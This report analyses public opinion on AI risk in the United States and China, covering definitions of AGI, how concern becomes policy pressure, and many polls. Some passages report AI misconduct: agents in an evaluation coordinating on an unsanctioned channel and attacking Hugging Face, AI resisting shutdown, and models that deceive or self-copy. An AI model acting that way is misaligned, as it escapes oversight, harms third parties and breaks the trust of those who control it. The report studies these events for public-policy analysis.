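# Public demand for AI governance in the United States and China: how it forms and whether it changes policy

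## From public concern to government decisions in two political systems

Governments in the United States and China are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while companies in both countries build increasingly capable systems. If most people in these countries worry about advanced AI, what has to happen before their governments act on that worry?

Officials can ignore an opinion that nobody acts on. They notice public demand, which is opinion that people act on by voting, writing to officials, protesting, petitioning or complaining. How worry becomes demand depends partly on what people are worried about, and the terms for these worries are imprecise.

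### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreement on which work or which people. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's founding charter defines it by performance on most economic work, which leaves unclear which tasks count and what "most" means, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people using the word differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who have speculated that current commercial models already reach a kind of AGI.

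Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions set different thresholds here too. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses a lower threshold, a system that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system could meet the second definition and fall well short of the first, so the choice of definition matters a good deal for a proposal to outlaw superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also allow that AGI, a step on the way to superintelligence, may turn out to be a "normal technology", with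 effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm, including loss of human control or human extinction. Some of the danger comes from people misusing AI, such as an attacker who uses it to help make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This would require a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability against people's intentions, and operates in a setting that gives it access to something important. The tendency can come from training that went slightly wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went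 to the old spot.

Specialists also use the narrower term existential risk, for outcomes humanity could not recover from. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists extinction, lasting disempowerment and an irreversible collapse of civilization. Everyday AI harms, by contrast, are those people can already experience, such as lost jobs, danger to children, fraud and higher power bills. Pollsters may count both as concern about AI, but a parent who wants rules for chatbots is not necessarily asking for rules about extinction.

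### The public or the experts

Some advocates argue that public pressure for AI rules is needed to counter the industry's political power. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, expect American policy to favor the industry unless the public mobilizes on a large scale, because technology companies lobby hard and the Trump administration already leans their way. Other campaigners argue that AI development needs the public's consent. In the press release that Hardin wrote, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, wants the public to have "a much stronger say".

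One argument for leaving AI governance to experts is that so little is known. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations, but a reader who worries more about acting too early has a reason to prefer patient specialists to an alarmed electorate. Another argument is that public attention follows vivid stories. Trippenbach and colleagues base their strategy on people's tendency to judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. This tendency is useful to campaigners, but it is a poor way to rank risks.

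*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) notes, however, that deference to experts favors business, because many members of expert committees are managers themselves or were appointed by firms. This bias is probably stronger in AI, since the companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest systems.

In practice the two camps overlap, because people can want the public to insist on rules and specialists to draft them. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", but it also asked AI labs and independent experts to write the safety protocols.

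### Six steps, and where each one fails

Between a person hearing about a risk and a government deciding something about it, there are roughly six steps.

1. Awareness: people hear that the risk exists. They may not, if news outlets find the subject dull or censors remove it.
2. Concern: they find the risk both bad and believable. Plenty of people hear about human extinction and file it with science fiction.
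3. Salience: the issue weighs with them against other issues. This is distinct from what they think about it. Someone can favor very strict AI rules and still care far more about the rent.
4. Organized action: worried people find one another, raise money and agree on a request. This fails when the law forbids such groups, or when everyone waits for somebody else to start one.
5. A route to officials: an election, a hearing, a comment period, a hotline. The route may be closed, or open only to complaints of another kind.
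6. A decision: officials may say yes, say no, or pass something weak enough that everyone goes home. Opponents get their turn here as well.

A hypothetical school bus driver in Ohio hears a radio interview about AI systems that resist being shut down and becomes frightened. In November she votes based on property taxes, as she always has, and no candidate learns of her fear. If she instead joins a local group that fills a hearing room, her state senator might introduce a bill to require outside testing of AI systems. The bill could still die in committee after a trade association warns of lost investment.

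In practice, a lobby can form before many people care about an issue, and governments sometimes act without public pressure, because of expert advice or rivalry with another country. So when a new AI law follows a poll showing public concern, the timing alone does not prove that the concern produced the law.

### Why salience matters

The bus driver's fear first stalled at the third step, and researchers have studied why public concern so often stalls there. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a study of the rules for corporate control in Europe and Japan, Culpepper (2010) concludes that business power falls as political salience rises. Voters cannot follow every issue. On the issues they don't follow, politicians have little to fear from them and hear mostly from organized interests that know the subject and will remember the vote. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Media coverage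 can disrupt it, because voters influence governments only when governments think voters are watching. Culpepper's position falls between that of scholars who hold that decisive voters set economic policy and that of scholars who hold that concentrated wealth does.

Public attention does not guarantee that the public wins. Culpepper's 2021 article discusses Switzerland, where citizens can force national votes. Business lost such votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on an inheritance tax, which business associations managed to present as fatal to small and medium-size companies.

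The public also has to agree on what it wants. Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns, in *Under what conditions can public opinion affect policy-making?*, find that when people care about an issue but disagree about the direction of reform, public opinion can push the issue up the agenda, and the governing parties then choose the direction. In their survey of eight European countries, about 72% of respondents supported more spending on education, but support fell to 48% when the question mentioned higher taxes and to 25% when the money would come from other welfare programs. Support for AI regulation might fall in the same way when a question mentions delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in AI.

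None of this research is about AI, and political scientists still disagree over how far American policy follows public opinion at all. But AI fits the pattern the research describes, in which organized interests and officials largely decide an issue by themselves when the public supports action but gives the issue low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues pointed to evidence that, as of 2025, the public broadly supported strong AI regulation but ranked AI low compared with other problems.

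### The American system

American voters elect a president, Congress, governors, state legislators and many local officials, so worried citizens can take their concerns to elected officials at every level of government. Congress makes laws for the whole country, and each of the fifty states makes its own. About half the states also let citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote through a ballot measure, but there is no national equivalent. The Constitution protects the right to form groups, protest and petition the government, and both campaigners against AI companies and the companies' lobbyists rely on that protection.

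People in the United States have many ways to press for government action, but the process is long. A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most contested bills need 60 of 100 votes, and then get the president's signature or survive a veto. Courts can strike down the resulting law. A federal law or order can also stop states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, which is called preemption. An industry that loses in several state legislatures can therefore try to reverse all those losses at the federal level.

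Americans want rules for AI but tend to distrust whoever would enforce them, whether technology companies or the government. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) collected surveys in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, and 63% of the public thought government regulators lack an adequate understanding of emerging technologies. Both figures date from 2023, but low trust in government goes back decades.

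### The Chinese system

In China, the Communist Party leads the state, and no opposition party may compete for power. Voters directly elect only deputies to local congresses, and the authorities screen the candidates. Party leaders set priorities, which the legislature and ministries turn into laws and regulations. Voters therefore cannot elect or remove national leaders based on whether they restrain AI.

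Chinese agencies publish many draft rules for public comment, though each agency decides what to do with the comments it gets. People can also take a grievance to a petition office, through the "letters and visits" system, or phone a city hotline about anything from noise to unpaid wages. Researchers have found that officials respond to many such complaints, even while censors remove other kinds of speech. Leaders who do not face elections still have reason to listen, because they can learn from complaints where trouble is building and which local officials are doing a bad job.

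These routes suit specific complaints. A victim of deepfake fraud can identify the fraud and the platform, but someone who fears that superintelligence will escape human control has no obvious office to contact. Concerns about catastrophic risk therefore seem more likely to reach Chinese leaders through scientists than through the public.

The earlier steps are narrower as well. The party supervises news outlets, and online platforms must take down banned content. AI services are subject to the same controls. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote security requirements from China's cybersecurity standards committee under which a provider must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. In the same document, which also covers political subversion, the committee wanted providers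 to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

Organizing is the hardest step in China. Citizens' groups must generally register with the state, often with an official sponsor, and the authorities can close any group they start to see as a rival.

Surveys in China report high trust in the central government, usually higher than trust in local officials. Some of that reported trust may reflect respondents' caution. If even part of it is real, people can worry about AI and still see no reason to press anyone to act, because they believe the central government is handling it.

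### Public warnings from 2023 to 2025

Warnings about catastrophic risk reached a mass audience through a few open statements. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on March 22, 2023. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Within a week, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (Semafor, 2025).

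Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Chinese scientists including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The sentence contained no specific policy request, which is presumably why so many competitors could sign it. That November, the American and Chinese governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged substantial risks from misuse of frontier AI and from problems controlling it.

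On October 22, 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Unlike the 2023 statements, which had addressed labs, governments and experts, this one made public consent a condition. More than 800 people signed at the start, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and, again, Ya-Qin Zhang. The American signatories ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count later passed 134,000, though signing a letter online takes less effort than almost any other way of expressing public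 demand.

The institute released an American poll the same day, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the poll's results, in which 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Respondents who did not support the status quo were not necessarily opposed to superintelligence. In April 2026, scholars from both countries took the warning to Capitol Hill at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

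## What Americans think about AI risk and how much it matters to them

Most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it, but they also tell pollsters that prices, health care and the war with Iran matter more to their vote. Pollsters measure concern, salience and support for particular policies with separate questions, but the results are easy to confuse. For instance, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This figure measures policy support rather than how people will vote, since a voter can prefer the stricter candidate on AI and still vote for the other one because of taxes.

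### How worried people are

The most useful survey of the year is probably the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it asked mostly the same people the same questions twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times. The margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points in each wave. In the first wave, 42% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 39% in the second. Only 17% and then 18% expected it to be positive, and about a third thought the good and bad would be equal.

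Other pollsters' figures for the share of Americans concerned about AI range from 47% to 80%, mostly because the polls offer different answers to choose from. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll phoned 1,397 adults on March 19–23 (margin 3.3 points) and asked how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said very or somewhat. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word on a list that described their feelings about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults on June 22–28 (margin 1.8 points) to weigh concern against excitement, and 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

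A middle option makes a similar difference. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the opposite. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from its regular survey with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. A majority, 52%, chose that. Just 39% said more harm, up from 31% in 2025, and 9% said more good. (Gallup also asked about society in general and not about daily life, which may account for some of the gap.)

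Questions about catastrophic risk are even harder to compare. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's second release called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be quite concerned about it but would hardly call it a high risk. The share of Americans who take the danger very seriously is probably closer to 33% than to 73%, since only 38% in the Quinnipiac poll were "very" concerned.

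The ABC poll, which the network ran with the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, is a good guide to how extinction ranks against other fears. According to ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), it covered 2,545 adults on October 9–13, with a margin of 2 points. Extinction came last of the five risks that ABC News reported:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73% saw a high risk
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
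- people losing the ability to make their own decisions: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Quinnipiac also found in September that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on particular areas of life, respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative impact, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where a majority (57%) expected a positive impact.

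People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete. This may partly explain why widespread worry leads to little political pressure.

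### Support for rules depends on the alternative

Support for AI regulation is high across pollsters. In Annenberg's summer wave, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults (margin of error 2.8 points), found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

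Public support for a policy often drops once a question mentions a downside, as it did for education spending in Europe. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower AI development, and support barely fell. But worried respondents may well see slower development as a benefit, so a question about higher prices or a delayed cancer drug would be a harder test.

Most Americans agree that someone should oversee AI, but they don't agree on who. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the RAND Corporation in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than the US government, private firms, a multinational partnership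 or any other option.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favors AI safety rules. The survey was conducted on June 10–11 and has a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Most of its policy questions asked respondents to pick one of two positions or say they were not sure. This is more demanding than asking whether someone supports a proposal, because picking one position means giving up the other. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

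Whether a majority or only a small minority supports a ban depends on the other answers a survey offers. Eight months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 respondents, surveyed between September 29 and October 5, 2025, opposed developing superhuman AI for now. That figure combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent prohibition. In the same survey, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development, which most people would not call a prohibition.

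| Pollster and date | Stopping option | Alternative | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Disagreeing | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is provably safe, or ever | Several, including development "as quickly as possible" | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
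| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The 82% and the 21% come from the same survey respondents. The policies are not identical, since "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's", but both amount to a halt until somebody shows that the systems are safe. The question format helps explain the gap, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the only alternative is to disagree. The institute also described the standards as guardrails that would stop AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control, so anyone who believed that description had little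 reason to want a ban as well. Much of the debate among experts is about whether real standards could provide that protection.

Support for banning local data centers also depends on the alternative offered. A ban won 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

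### Opt-in panels and pollsters with a cause

Annenberg, Pew and Ipsos use panels that they or their contractors recruit at random, so nearly every household has a known chance of being invited. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, where people sign themselves up, usually for small rewards. It then weighted the answers to match likely voters on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures, and people who sign up for online surveys may still differ from everyone else in how they feel about technology. The usual formula for the margin of error also assumes random selection, so the institute's 4.2 points is likely too small.

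Some polls on AI come from advocacy groups whose positions match the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its poll found a majority against superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute wants binding safeguards, and in its poll they beat every alternative. An advocacy group can shape its findings without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, the alternatives and which result to present first. For example, the AI Policy Institute's no-regulation option places all responsibility for illegal activity on users. An opponent of regulation would probably have described that option in terms of innovation or existing law.

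The institute's summaries also sometimes overstate its data. According to one chart's heading, more than 65% of Republicans support every oversight measure the institute tested, but elsewhere in the same publication only 61% of Republicans back government-led standards and 49% back coordination with allies. Some of its polling is clearly aimed at politicians. For *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters in toss-up House districts and competitive Senate states, and 81% of each group preferred guardrails to no regulation.

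The institute does publish its full question wording, and in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, with closely matching results. Because YouGov used identical wording, the repeat could reveal a problem with the sample but not with the questions. Stronger evidence for the broad finding comes from universities and news organizations that aren't campaigning on the issue. Their polls find similar majorities for oversight, but much less support for any particular form of it.

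### Who is more worried

Women are more worried about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and the AI Policy Institute found a gap of 18 points on whether people were more concerned than excited. Concern varies little with income except among the richest households. The share who were very concerned was 39% or 40% in every income band up to $200,000 a year, and 31% above that. Excitement differs more by income. In households above $200,000, 52% of people were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households below $50,000.

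Polls disagree about whether older or younger Americans worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. In Annenberg's summer wave, however, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Gallup also found that 47% of adults under 30 say AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and the largest rise of any age group. In Quinnipiac's March poll, concern barely varied from Gen Z to the baby boomers. Wording explains part of the disagreement, because a young person can be excited about AI and still expect it to be bad for the country. Opt-in panels also tend to be least reliable for young adults, so randomly recruited samples deserve more weight where the results conflict. Young Americans probably use AI more than older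 Americans do and expect worse from it.

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but most people in both parties are concerned. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they were very concerned, while 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

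The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and the parties were two to six points apart on its main safety questions. In Annenberg's summer wave, by contrast, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. The most likely explanation is that an off switch for dangerous AI is not yet associated with either party, while Annenberg asked about the government's record, which is partly a question about Donald Trump when a Republican is in the White House.

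### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

AI regulation divides Democrats and Republicans less than immigration or the economy does. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a question from the spring wave that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said about the same, more than in any other area. The share of Democrats who thought Harris would have done better was 65 points higher than the share of Republicans, a large gap but the smallest of the eight.

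Neither party has the trust of most Americans on AI. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest "neither" share for any of the 13 issues in the poll. The Democrats had a larger lead, 42% to 29%, in Quinnipiac's September poll of registered voters, but respondents who saw no difference between the parties had to volunteer that answer, while the ABC poll offered "neither" as an option.

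Americans' views on AI show some signs of dividing by party, mainly over everyday AI harms and Trump's handling of AI. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and that much of the increase came from Democrats. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% of 1,000 respondents said Trump had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March. Even so, Republicans in the same poll opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%.

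### How much it matters to voters

The best-known figure for salience comes from AP-NORC, a polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. It surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, with a margin of 3.9 points. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. For the economy it was 85%, for the cost of living 84%, for health care 69% and for the war with Iran 64%. (These may be figures for registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 62% for the war among all adults.)

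For an issue that hardly figured in earlier elections, 35% seems like quite a lot. But respondents could name several issues, so they could name AI without dropping anything else. Stricter measures give lower results. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, 16% named AI as a policy priority in September. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year.

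The Economist/YouGov (2026) set the hardest test by asking 1,685 citizens for their single most important issue on November 9–11, the week after the midterms. An issue that ranks third or fourth for millions of people may barely register on such a question. The question fairly measures what dominates a vote, but it will miss an issue that decides a voter's choice between two candidates who agree on prices. AP-NORC's question has the opposite fault because it captures anything a voter thinks ought to matter.

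Gallup's October list shows that "AI" can mean different things as an election issue. EconoTimes reports that 30% of the registered voters Gallup surveyed on October 1–19 called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list, and notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. A voter who is angry about a data center may be thinking of the power bill, the water supply or the noise, so campaigners for rules on superintelligence can't assume that voter supports them. The AP-NORC figure is also hard to interpret, because the 35% for "artificial intelligence" includes both people afraid of extinction and people afraid of layoffs.

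All of these are also people's own predictions of what will influence their vote, and the exit poll is a closer check on what did. Still, the upward trend is clear enough. Navigator's figure had more than doubled since December, and Blue Rose found that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue.

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public had never seen an incident so close to what people who warn about loss of control had been describing, which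 makes it a good test of whether a vivid event can shift opinion on catastrophic risk.

To find out, we need surveys that asked the same questions before and after, but there are few. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI capture a single point in time. Pew's question is good for tracking change, but its latest reading is from June, when the share of people more concerned than excited was only 2 points higher than a year before. Annenberg's second wave ended on July 19, and about half its interviews took place in June, so it works better as a second baseline than as a test of what changed afterward.

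Quinnipiac asked in March and again on September 24–27 whether people expected AI to do more harm or more good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm than good, compared with 53% of the 1,202 adults interviewed in September. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. With samples of this size, a change of less than about 5 points could be chance, so opinion may have shifted slightly, but not by much.

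Several things could explain this. Many people may never have heard of Hugging Face, or may have seen the break-in as a quarrel between technology companies. Opinion may have jumped in August and slipped back by late September. The survey question may also be unsuited to detecting a reaction, since an attack by AI agents on a software platform needn't change what anyone expects from AI in daily life. Concern about AI was also so common by March that it had limited room to grow.

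In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves, far more than chance would explain, while views of AI's overall impact and of regulation barely changed. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to an AI data center in the respondent's community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. Since most of Annenberg's increase must have come before news of the break-in at Hugging Face could spread, concerns about electricity and water explain it better than the break-in does. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

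The break-in may have affected how much AI matters to Americans more than how concerned they are about it. Navigator's figure doubled between December and September, and the share of people who told the UMass Poll that Trump was handling AI poorly also rose. Both changes are consistent with an effect of the break-in, but AI was already climbing the issue rankings in January, and Trump was unpopular on nearly everything by September. Quinnipiac found in September, after a summer of warnings about rogue agents, that 73% were concerned about human survival. Its March release included no such question, so the poll can't show whether concern rose over the summer, and the September figure is only a baseline for the next incident.

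## What people in China think about AI risk, and how far surveys can show it

In polls, people in China express far more optimism about AI than Americans do. That optimism is hard to interpret because few organizations publish polls on AI in China, respondents there have reasons to be careful about what they tell strangers, and most questions are about AI products rather than catastrophic risk.

### Two international surveys

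The most quoted comparison comes from a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents per country. They matched most national samples to official statistics on gender, age and region. In China, 69% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026).

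Many of these respondents were probably not thinking about AI in general. For questions about AI in society, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about AI systems in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, or AI that helps managers hire. People thinking about medical diagnosis may well have had a more positive view than they would have had if they were thinking about superintelligence. Americans were assigned the same way, so the comparison between the countries is fair, but it is weak evidence of what people in either country think about catastrophic risk.

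*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the Chinese results by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI and 51% had experienced or observed some. Their answers on misinformation nearly matched the global figures. In China, 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because it might be AI-generated, the same share as globally, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation, compared with 87% globally.

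The Chinese sample stood out for its confidence in current safeguards, which 69% considered sufficient, compared with 29% of Americans. (The separate question about benefits and risks happened to produce the same percentage.) About half of Chinese respondents knew of some law or policy on AI in their country, while fewer than 17% of Americans did. Still, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI regulation is needed, compared with just over 70% of Americans. Satisfaction with the safeguards may help keep worry from turning into public demand.

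The other big comparison uses Ipsos polling data reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In March and April 2025, Ipsos asked adults whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, as Zilan Qian notes in the magazine Asterisk. The Chinese share had risen by 9 percentage points since 2022. China also had one of the two highest levels of excitement about AI, and fewer than half of its respondents were nervous about it.

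Stanford HAI cautions that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not include them in its own reports, which makes them harder to check. China is also missing from the chart that would be most useful here, which shows whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last of the 30 countries included, at 31%.

### A question about uncontrolled superintelligence

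Chinese researchers have asked the public directly about loss of control over AI. For the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing collected 2,000 valid online responses from mainland adults in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how much of a threat each of 17 dangers posed to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

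Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence "becoming a reality" ranked 13th among the dangers, with an average score of 2.86. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first (3.60), online misinformation fifth (3.21), and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields seventh (3.05).

Ranking 13th of 17 is weak evidence of indifference to uncontrolled AI, because even nuclear war scored only 2.66. About 30% of respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high or very high threat, 38% rated it low or very low, and most of the rest chose the middle. So a sizable minority takes the danger seriously when asked about it, but they may not think about it otherwise. When the same survey asked what was making the world safer or less safe, fewer than 20% picked technological development as a current source of risk, while 61% picked regional conflicts.

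### Students at two elite universities

The most detailed survey on the subject covers a very unusual group, students at China's two most prestigious universities. On April 18–20, 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua. They recruited through "Treehole", online forums that only current students can use, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). *Survey*, published in China Brief, compares the results with American polls from 2022 and 2023.

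| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Worry about AI's effects on your own life | 31% worried, 49% not | 72% worried little or not at all |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 55–82% in favor, depending on wording |
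| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% say very or somewhat likely |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% say at least moderately likely |

The students were more optimistic than Americans about AI's effect on society but apparently more worried about its effect on their own lives. This is the reverse of the American pattern, in which people fear more for the country than for themselves. The difference could be due only to timing, since the American figure dates from 2023 and AI was much more prominent a year later. It could also reflect the job market the students were about to enter.

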